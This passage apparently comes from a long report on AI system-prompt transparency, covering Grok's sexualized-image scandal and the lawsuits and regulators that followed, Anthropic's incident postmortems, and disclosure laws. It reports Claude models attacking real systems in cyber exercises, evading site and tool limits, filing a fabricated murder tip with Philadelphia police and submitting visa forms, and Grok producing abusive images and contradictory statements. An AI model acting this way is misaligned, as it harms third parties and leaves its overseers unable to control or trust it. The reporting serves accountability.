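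Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards for AI products, told Belanger that the instruction was "silly". He argued that users can hide their intentions and that even innocent requests can produce inappropriate pictures. Someone who asks for a picture of a girl modeling at swimming lessons may want an advertisement for a swimming school. But if the model learned from pictures that pair such phrases with young people in revealing clothes, it may draw the girl that way. Georges recommended separate systems to check both the request and the finished picture. He has a commercial interest in that advice, but it is sound, because a check on the finished picture doesn't depend on guessing what the user wanted.

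Belanger reports only one defense of the wording, from a document xAI published in August 2025. In it, xAI acknowledged that "malignant intent" is hard to tell from "mere curiosity", but thought Grok could refuse clear requests without blocking curious people. The wording is reasonable for conversation, since eighteen-year-olds are teenagers and many people call adult women girls. The next example in the rules, that AI-generated invoices are not necessarily fraudulent, suggests that xAI was trying to reduce needless refusals of all kinds. But the wording is riskier for photographs, because a wrong guess about a girl's age may produce an illegal picture of a real child, whereas a wrong guess about a fictional character usually harms no particular person.

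Most of the people in the images were adult women, and the main problem for them is that xAI's list of forbidden activities omits sexual images of real adults, though it covers phishing, hacking and illegal weapons. The rules allow dark or violent sexual content only in fiction, so they don't authorize undressing a real person in an image, but they don't forbid it either.

xAI did forbid its users to do this. Its acceptable-use policy, in effect since January 2025, bans depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". That would not cover every bikini picture, but it would cover the worst ones. Yet the safety rules tell Grok not to "enforce additional content policies". Read literally, xAI banned something and told its chatbot not to enforce the ban. xAI may have left enforcement to other software, but it has not said so, and the contradiction is a better argument against the published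 rules than the phrase about good intent.

### Whether the chat rules reached the image tool

Criticism of the wording matters much less if the rules never applied to the images. In the copied prompt, xAI tells the chat model that it can edit images on request, so xAI apparently expected the model given the safety rules to handle such requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), which covers a later model, describes a chat model that produces only text and calls a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to make pictures. A chat model given strict rules could decline to call that tool.

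But X also had an "edit image" button, and the Grok app had its own image generator with a "spicy" mode. Requests made through either may have skipped the chat model. None of the 13 tools listed in the copied prompt makes or edits images. The reply bot on X also had a separate prompt when xAI first published the files in May 2025, and it is unclear whether the safety rules applied to the bot.

The company's latest account, from November 2026, doesn't mention these rules. In it, SpaceX Super Intelligence, the SpaceX company now responsible for Grok, said that classifiers screen every request before Grok makes an image and check every image afterward. Readers of the repository could not tell whether those classifiers were already running in December 2025. If they were, they failed on a huge scale, and if they weren't, their absence explains the large number of sexualized images better than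 any sentence in a prompt.

Outsiders would normally investigate by repeating the requests under controlled conditions, but they can't do this for sexualized images of children because making one is generally a crime, even for a researcher. They could use photographs of consenting adults, but they couldn't turn off the published rules inside X to see whether anything changed. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-generated abuse material, said in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that she could not see Grok's internal safety systems.

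Grok's published safety rules clearly banned child abuse material, but Grok made the images anyway. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) proposes that companies document where each prompt is in use, who approved it and how reliably it works. Even a note from xAI on which products used the safety file would have settled much of this argument.

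### An apology without an author

xAI published no postmortem. After the July 2025 posts it had named three faulty instructions, but this time it did not say which safeguards had failed, who had approved opening the feature to everyone, or whether anyone had tested it on photographs of real people.

On December 28, Grok posted an image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16, in sexualized clothing. A user then asked Grok to apologize, and it wrote that it deeply regretted the incident and that xAI was reviewing its safeguards. Many news outlets reported this as an apology, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's “apology”* (2026) pointed out that the text was a chatbot's answer to a request. The reporters found no acknowledgment from xAI, X or Musk. According to Orland's *No, Grok can't really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual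 images* (2026), the same account also dismissed the critics, writing "It's just pixels".

Lawyers have treated Grok's posts as company admissions. The City of Baltimore writes that the companies "admitted" to lapses in safeguards "through tweets posted on Grok's public account". One of the posts it quotes ends with "(214 chars)", a character count that a human spokesperson would probably have removed. A judge would first have to decide whether a bot's reply counts as the company's own statement. xAI's choice to let Grok post under its own brand favors the plaintiffs, but nothing suggests that Grok had information about what xAI's engineers were doing, which favors the companies.

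Grok's statements also contradict one another. When a woman complained about a picture, Grok's reply was that it could not make images at all. xAI could quote such denials if plaintiffs were allowed to quote Grok's confessions. An employee's reply is much better evidence. On January 1, Parsa Tajik, a member of xAI's technical staff, answered a user who had raised the problem of children's photographs, which shows that someone at the company knew about it by then.

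### Two lawsuits that quote the prompts

Grok told a South Carolina woman that it could not make images. She had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on January 2, and the next day found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. The picture stayed up for three days, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026). She sued on January 23.

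Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026), quotes a published prompt for Grok 4.1, which states that Grok has "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless the prompt sets some elsewhere. Her lawyers conclude that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to make any adult sexual content people requested, but they ignore the exception and assume that the prompt controlled the image tool. Their argument is stronger when they point out that the safety rules did not tell Grok to avoid deepfakes of women. Citing the acceptable-use policy would have strengthened this point, but their passage on prompts does not mention it.

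Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI on March 16. In *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), their lawyers quote the instruction to assume good intent and the line about the word "teenage", and date the published text to November 6, 2025. But they allege that the perpetrator used Grok through another company's app, and the published prompts are for xAI's own chatbot. The first plaintiff learned of the images of her on December 6, before xAI opened the editing feature to everyone on X, so her case is not really about the January images.

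The teenagers' lawyers mainly argue that no written rule can stop a model that makes sexual images of adults from also making them of children, so the only safe course is to block all sexual images. If they are right, better wording in the prompts would not have helped.

The lawyers expanded the suit in July 2026 to accuse X and xAI of obstructing police investigations, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026). Michigan Public reported that one of the lawyers said investigators had told a new plaintiff that her stepfather used Grok because it responded to his requests more readily than other models did. That account is secondhand, but if investigators can confirm it, it would be more useful than a line from the repository because it concerns what Grok did.

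The South Carolina suit also shows how publishing prompts can put a company at a disadvantage. It contrasts xAI with OpenAI and Google, which do not publish their products' prompts, and credits both with instructions against deepfakes because "it has been reported" that they have them. xAI's lawyers have to defend the exact wording of its prompts, while its competitors benefit from unconfirmed reports about theirs. A company could avoid this by publishing nothing, or by publishing rules it would be willing to defend in court.

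### What officials relied on

Government bodies have mostly started from the images and from what the companies promised the public.

| Action | Date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Opened an investigation January 12, 2026 | X's duty to protect British users from illegal content |
| California attorney general | Announced an investigation January 14 | The images |
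| Letter from 35 attorneys general | January 23 | The images, which they want xAI to stop and remove |
| European Commission | Opened proceedings January 26 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok |
| Baltimore lawsuit | March 24 | X's rules, xAI's acceptable-use policy and marketing |
| Oregon and Virginia lawsuits | Announced November 23 | Claims about safety, and alleged weak safeguards |
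| New Mexico lawsuit | December 1 | Missing safeguards, alleged internal warnings and "spicy" marketing |

The North Carolina Department of Justice announced the letter in *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), and two more signers soon joined. The EU has since banned nudification apps, as of December 2.

Baltimore's complaint is the clearest example of using a company's rules without its prompts. X promised zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and banned nonconsensual intimate images. Baltimore argues that both promises were deceptive because Grok itself was making and posting such material. The city only has to show that the assurances were false and mattered to consumers, not which instruction caused a picture, and the complaint's section on deception never mentions the GitHub prompts. The complaint also cites a website for the statement that the spicy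 mode did not accept photographs of real people. It attributes that statement to the companies' marketing, but the website doesn't appear to belong to them.

According to Silverman, Oregon makes a similar argument and adds that xAI and X submitted 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation in January 2026, up from 116,850 in December. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies also file more reports when they search harder. Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Virginia goes further, alleging that Musk's companies "intentionally released a product that inundated their platforms" with abuse material.

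New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned the companies about Grok. The state's announcement does not say when they gave these warnings, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). Warnings from before Christmas Eve would help the state much more than warnings from January. A postmortem could have supplied the dates. Without one, the state will probably need internal records. The New Mexico, Oregon and Virginia suits were less than two weeks old on December 5 and still rest on allegations.

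SpaceX Super Intelligence responded to Oregon and Virginia by blaming people who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. Some users did look for ways around the limits, but this doesn't explain the public posts of early January, when a plain request for a bikini was often enough to get a sexualized image.

### The repository under SpaceX

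xAI restricted Grok's image features twice in January without changing anything in the prompt repository, which it had last updated on November 18, 2025. It may have made the changes in other software, such as filters. Or it may have rewritten the prompts without publishing them, despite its promise in May 2025 that the public could comment on every change.

The last update came 11 weeks before SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI on February 2, 2026, so SpaceX did not cause the lapse. It had not resumed the updates by September. People were still trying to use the repository in May, when SourcePulse counted three new issues (GitHub's term for questions and complaints) in 30 days and rated the maintainers' responsiveness "inactive".

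xAI has published the prompts for at least one other product. Willison found the main system prompt for Grok Build, its coding agent, in the program's released source code. Anyone who builds the program from that code can see which instructions it contains, which the chatbot's repository never made possible. But xAI released the code in a single commit, so readers can't see how the instructions developed. One of the published prompts, written for the helper agents that Grok Build can start, forbids them to reveal it.

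## Anthropic's incident reports of 2025 and 2026

xAI published no postmortem on the sexualized images, so the people suing it have to work out for themselves what failed. Anthropic has explained its own failures much more fully. Between September 2025 and October 2026 it reported on faulty servers, on a coding assistant that had got worse, and on models that took actions on other organizations' websites. Users had complained about the servers and the coding assistant for weeks and wanted to know the cause. But when Claude filled in a form on a police website, the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them.

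### Three server bugs, August 2025

In early August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, that it could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three bugs in its infrastructure, the machines and software that run a model after training.

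The earliest bug, which began on August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made this far more common. Another bug, which began on August 25, occasionally assigned high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle.

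The third bug also affected how Claude picks each token. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random from the most likely candidates. Anthropic spreads this work over many chips, and on one type of chip some steps used more precise numbers than others. Parts of the system could therefore get different results for which token was most likely, and the software sometimes left that token out of the draw. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed it had fixed the underlying problem, and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in which a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips were handling together.

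The same prompt could therefore work once and fail the next time. Users who disagreed about Claude's quality could all be right, and a user who repeated a question to prove the fault might get a good answer.

Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. To protect privacy, the company also limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, and this kept the engineers from examining the bad answers. Anthropic admitted that it knew complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints spiked on August 29, it did not immediately suspect the change it had made to its servers that day.

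### Counting requests and counting users

Anthropic was vague about the scale at first. In an early September notice quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*, the company wrote that one bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests for almost a month. In the postmortem, Anthropic reported that 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31, and that about 30 percent of Claude Code users had sent at least one message that went to the wrong type of server.

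These figures are compatible because people send many messages. If each request independently has a probability $p$ of going astray, the chance that a user who sends $n$ requests meets the bug at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If requests were independent, a user's chance of encountering the bug at least once would reach 30 percent after about 45 requests at the initial rate of 0.8 percent, and nearly 30 percent after two requests at the rate of the worst hour. But the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's system tends to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. That concentrates the bad answers on fewer people, so some users had a much worse month than the averages suggest. The notice was accurate about requests but gave little idea of how many users had encountered the bug.

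Users could compare these numbers with their own experience. Anthropic reported that the routing bug had affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's cloud service, and a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) wrote that this "matches my experience". Another commenter inferred that the long-memory servers must give worse answers to short requests, perhaps because they compress what they store. Anthropic had not explained why those servers did worse, which mattered beyond the bug because some customers would soon choose the longer memory deliberately.

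For the other two bugs, Anthropic gave the affected models and dates but not the share of requests affected. In response to accusations that the decline was deliberate, it said it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders had to trust this statement because only Anthropic's internal records could prove it, though the details support it. A company trying to save money would have no reason to insert Thai into English answers, and Anthropic had shared a demonstration of one fault with the engineers responsible for the chip software, who could have contradicted its account.

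Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, was glad to see so much detail, although he thought the episode had damaged the company's reputation for reliability. The dated notices also let readers check the company's claim that the incident was resolved. Anthropic marked it as resolved on September 17 in its public status record, *Model output quality* (2025), but wrote in the linked postmortem that it was still rolling out the routing fix on Amazon's cloud service. The bug had affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests there, so few people would have noticed.

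### Claude Code gets worse, spring 2026

Anthropic promised in 2025 to develop more sensitive tests and to run them continuously on the systems its customers use. Six months later, users of Claude Code, its programming agent, were complaining again, and again Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

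| Change | In effect | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Claude thought less before answering, which was faster but worse |
| Faulty deletion of old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Claude wrote worse code |

With the new line in the system prompt, Anthropic told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. It had tested the line for several weeks without finding a problem. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not name the test or say whether 3 percent meant percentage points.

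Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's prompt, so users first saw the official text of the line in the report. They could then add it to their own prompts and measure its effect on the code Claude writes, which makes it the easiest of the three causes to check. But Anthropic wrote that the line was harmful "in combination with other prompt changes", which it did not quote. The line was also in use for only four days, so it cannot explain complaints from March.

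None of the three changes was in effect between April 10 and April 16. If Anthropic's list is complete, Claude Code should have recovered that week, at least for people who had installed the corrected version. Users can check this against their own records. The software engineer Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool uses (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away, and that it reasoned less deeply. Either the lower effort or the deleted reasoning could produce that pattern. InfoQ noted that Anthropic's report did not confirm all her claims but described similar symptoms.

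Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". The reduction in effort was also deliberate. Anthropic's own tests had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent, but it accepted this because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed to freeze. Yet Anthropic wrote in the same report that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is defensible if "model" means only the weights, which had not changed, and users could still choose high effort. But the distinction made no difference to the answers given to users who never changed the setting.

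This decision is also the clearest case so far of users successfully contesting a company's reasons. Anthropic had told users what it changed and why in a message inside the program, so they could dispute the reasons without first having to prove a hidden cause. They replied that they would rather have a more intelligent default and choose less effort for simple tasks. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 it reversed the change. It called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff".

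Anthropic also gave all subscribers a fresh usage allowance on April 23, partly to make up for the deletion bug, which it believed had used up their allowances faster. It had offered nothing comparable in 2025. The company promised to have more staff use the public version, to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model, and to introduce risky changes gradually. Customers can't inspect any of this, though they would probably notice another decline.

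### Claude on other people's websites

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic first reported incidents in which Claude had taken offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In a fuller analysis published on September 9, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, but that the misbehavior was narrow in scope because they kept trying to solve the exercise and never tried to hide evidence.

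Anthropic also published a transcript so that others could build on its analysis, along with evidence against the most reassuring explanation, that Claude thought everything was simulated. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, acknowledged a greater risk of harm and attacked anyway. A reader could accept every fact in the report and still dispute Anthropic's view of how serious the behavior was.

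Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers milder behavior in more ordinary tasks. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that was supposed to require a token or payment, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

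Anthropic did not name the organizations and gave less detail than usual, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Secrecy is easier to justify for a server with a flaw that someone else could exploit than for a public form that anyone can fill in, although an agency might have other reasons to want privacy.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

One agency, the Philadelphia police, identified itself. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through the department's website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It added that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports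 that it left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) carried the police's account and described Anthropic's report as still to come. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police searched their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. This supports Anthropic's claim that the impact was minimal, but it was minimal because a spam filter caught the tip. The police objected to the danger as well as the result, pointing out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators. They said technology companies must keep their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

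Anthropic attributed most of the behavior in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, but the account in Fortune suggests a simpler explanation for the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic had asked the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. Sending a tip is an obvious task for a page that asks the public for tips about a murder. Claude still should not have invented a witness, but Anthropic had designed a test that let it act on live websites. Calling the result an unintended action by the model draws attention away from that decision.

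Anthropic's remedies address both explanations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing Claude's training to make such behavior less likely. Cutting off access is the more convincing step, because a model that can't reach a police website can't send it a false tip, whatever its training. Outsiders can't confirm that the restriction is in place, but any further submission from an internal test would show that it had failed.

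### Eleven weeks of silence

The police also complained that the company had not told them for months, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. The full delay lasted 81 days, from July 18 to October 7.

Most of that time probably passed before Anthropic knew. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reprints a government statement that the company discovered the incidents in late September. If those incidents include the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic failed to notice it for about ten weeks and then took one or two weeks to tell the police. Anthropic could say it needed the one or two weeks to investigate and find the right people to contact. The ten weeks are harder to defend, because Anthropic had set the test and could have checked afterward what its model had sent to real websites.

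Anthropic had even carried out a related search. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, describes automated monitors that searched transcripts of the company's recent internal tests for models that had broken out of their test environments. Those monitors covered unreleased models, whereas Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since the previous year. They also looked for escapes, and a model that fills in a form on a website it is allowed to visit has not escaped. Because Anthropic was searching for a repeat of incidents it already knew about, it had little chance of finding this one.

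Anthropic can fairly reply that the police would never have learned of the tip without its report, because the message was in a spam folder and nothing connected it to Claude. A company that never searched its own records would have had no discovery date to criticize. That is a reason to credit Anthropic for disclosing the tip, but it doesn't excuse the ten-week delay. Complaints about delay are useful partly because they give companies a reason to search sooner.

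The federal government made the same complaint more forcefully. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that deals with the leading AI companies, said "delayed notification" and inadequate remedies "will not be tolerated". It called the use of government systems "fraudulent", which is much harsher than Anthropic's "unintended", and said AI companies must report incidents immediately. Curi and colleagues noted that it did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report, so the statement was more a demand than an incident reporting law.

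The task force also expected "full transparency" toward the public, which is hard to reconcile with omitting the agencies' names. A State Department official then disclosed one of the missing cases. An Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on October 8, the day before it published the report. The official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that its systems had not been compromised. The official's account agrees with Anthropic's assessment of the harm, but it also shows that the model was still submitting forms to the same agency three months after the first, apparently without anyone at the company noticing.

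### Customers and strangers

The three main episodes differed less in how long Anthropic took to explain them than in what the people affected could do in the meantime. Anthropic explained the server bugs 43 days after the first one appeared, the Claude Code problems after 50 days, and the Philadelphia tip after 81. Customers had already noticed the bugs and the Claude Code problems, so they could compare notes, keep records, switch to another company's model, or, with Claude Code, raise the effort setting again. The police could do none of this because they did not know there was anything to respond to.

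Customers can also tell when a report is incomplete. If Anthropic had named two bugs in 2025 and left the third running, people would have kept complaining. The October report has no such check. It covers the cases Anthropic had "identified to date", and an organization that received a form from Claude and thought it was ordinary has no reason to come forward. Philadelphia and the State Department could confirm what happened to them, but nobody outside the company can say how many others there were.

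The police were in a strong position for outsiders. Reporters wanted their account, and officials met with Anthropic's representatives (Rosenberg, 2026, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*). A small business whose website Claude had misused would have less influence, and a murder victim's family would not have received the notice, since Anthropic sent it to the police.

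## Legal duties to disclose, and ways to check what is disclosed

The two American state laws on AI incidents would not have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip. California's covers much more serious events, and New York's has not taken effect. A European code of practice and a federal purchasing memo go further in covering system prompts. But nearly everything disclosed under these rules goes to officials, so someone who wants to contest a chatbot's answer still depends on what the company chooses to publish.

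| Rule | In force in December 2026? | Who receives the material | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, prompts and behavior specifications | Yes, for signatories | The EU's AI Office | At most a summary |
| EU incident reports | Yes | The AI Office | Nothing by default |
| Federal memo M-26-04 | Yes, until December 2027 | The agency buying the model | Nothing by default |
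| California's SB 53 | Yes | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Risk frameworks and model reports, but not incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, starts January 1, 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, plus anonymized yearly totals from 2028 |

### Prompts for the European AI Office

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk, and it presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. The duties began on August 2, 2025, with the European Commission to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI,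 Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral as signatories to the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position.

Under Measure 7.1 of the EU code's safety chapter, signatories must describe how they intend a model to behave, including the principles it should follow, which of those take priority, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. They put this in a Model Report, which they give to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

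The measure mentions only "the system prompt", but a company may use many system prompts with one model. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt had a line about taking a nonpartisan view of loaded political questions, and its API prompt did not. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that signatories must submit the prompts for all of their own products that use the model, because the AI Office needs them to judge whether the company's safeguards match the model's risks. If Chan is right, Anthropic must give the Office its prompts for Claude Code and for chats with web search, which it does not publish. But Chan is a researcher at a nonprofit, and this interpretation does not bind the Office. The interpretation also leaves out prompts that other companies write when they build on a model, such as the health app's instructions about abortion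 in the opening example.

The public sees little of this. The AI Act requires the Office to keep what it receives confidential, and signatories have to publish only a summary of their reports, where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI and Google have therefore promised to give a regulator system prompts that their users can read only in leaked copies. As a result, a user who complains to the Office about an answer can't quote the instruction that led to it.

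### What federal buyers may ask for

Executive Order 14319, whose first example was the Gemini pictures, lets vendors show that a model is neutral by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents. The guidance for carrying it out asks for less. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the memo known as M-26-04, agencies buying a language model must request four things:

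- the acceptable-use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the order's principles

Under the memo, agencies may request system prompts if they think the planned use calls for it. The memo specifically mentions instructions for questions on which reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Agencies may likewise request details of post-training work that affects accuracy, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests.

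A vendor can therefore win a federal contract without showing anyone a prompt. If an agency asks for one, the memo does not require anyone to publish it. Journalists could request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law exempts confidential business information. The agency is better placed than an ordinary user. It should write the transparency terms into the contract as material conditions, so it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

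The memo does not bind national security systems, so it may not cover some of the Pentagon's uses of Grok. Agencies that buy an image generator should follow the same guidance on documents where practicable, which partly settles a question the order left open. The memo lapses on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

### Incident reports that stay with officials

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only four kinds of event count:

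- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars in damage.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

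Gemini's pictures, GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler would almost certainly fall outside this list. A single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably fall outside it too, unless someone could show that the developer had lost control of the model.

The European definition is broader, because the AI Act counts a single death as a serious incident if an AI system led to it, even indirectly. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code requires an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company must describe the chain of events and the model's part in it, and analyze the root cause. This amounts to a compulsory postmortem, but the company writes it for the authorities rather than the people harmed.

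California's reports are also closed to the public, because the legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories as California but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It also exempts the reports from disclosure. From 2028 a state office will publish anonymized, combined information each year, so readers may learn what kinds of incidents occurred but not at which company. The attorney general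 can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the act does not give injured people a right to sue. In both states, members of the public can also file incident reports, but officials are required to review only the developers' reports.

Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This duty to give reasons is narrow, and Anthropic had no such duty when it deleted the lines on dependence from Claude's prompt. Companies that remove trade secrets or security details from these documents must also describe what kind of material they removed and why. A similar note on a published prompt would show readers where the tool instructions had been, but neither law requires companies to publish prompts.

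Some companies are better prepared for these duties than others. Anthropic has published a document on how its staff identify incidents and meet the legal deadlines. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey showed no written requirement to notify any outside body, though California's deadline applies to OpenAI regardless.

### Which companies publish prompts

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and xAI, of the companies it compared, published their chatbots' system prompts. Its updated comparison, which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, adds Mistral and again finds that only Anthropic and xAI publish them.

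| Company | Model compared | System prompt | Behavior specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Published for its apps, without tool descriptions | Published |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Published, but out of date | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | None | Published |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | None |
| Meta | Muse Spark | None | Promised |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | None | None |
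| Z.ai | GLM-5 | None | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | None | None |
| Mistral | Large 3 | None | None |

The institute still describes xAI as publishing its prompts "regularly", which overstates how often it does so. It dates the last update to December 2025, but the repository's history shows an earlier date. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was the only company on the list with reasonably current prompts. It still does not meet the institute's definition of full transparency, which requires the exact text in use, a history of versions, and an explanation of the main choices. Anthropic provides the history, part of the text, and very few explanations.

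When the Future of Life Institute compiled *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), DeepSeek and Meta were among the developers that released their models' weights. Anyone who runs such a model can write its system prompt, and so knows exactly what it says. This did not help people who used the companies' own apps, because neither company disclosed the prompt for its service.

### Ways to verify a published prompt

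After Grok's antisemitic posts, Willison proposed publishing system prompts automatically from the live system. This would prevent accidental gaps in the public record if it captured the complete instructions, but outsiders would still have to trust that the company has no second way of sending instructions to the model.

Disclosures would be easier to trust if companies attached to each answer a hash of the system prompt's fixed instructions. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different hash. A user who got a strange answer could use the hash to look up which version of the instructions was in use. A dishonest company could attach a false hash, but that would be a dated false statement that a court could check against the company's servers.

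Auditors with access to the servers can look for hidden instructions directly. Chan suggests that the AI Office ask signatories whether their submitted prompts are up to date, compare the prompts with leaked copies, and request documents on how the company prevents unauthorized changes. The first check depends on the company answering truthfully, and the second on leaks of uncertain quality. The third is more promising, because poor control over changes contributed to all three of Grok's prompt incidents in 2025. Auditors would also need a log of every version, since an auditor who visited once a year would almost certainly miss instructions that lasted only 16 hours, as Grok's did in July 2025.

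Special hardware can do part of the auditor's job through a process called attestation. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot easily read or alter. The processor hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software that auditors have inspected. If that software also signs a hash of the prompt behind each answer, the user can confirm which instructions the model received.

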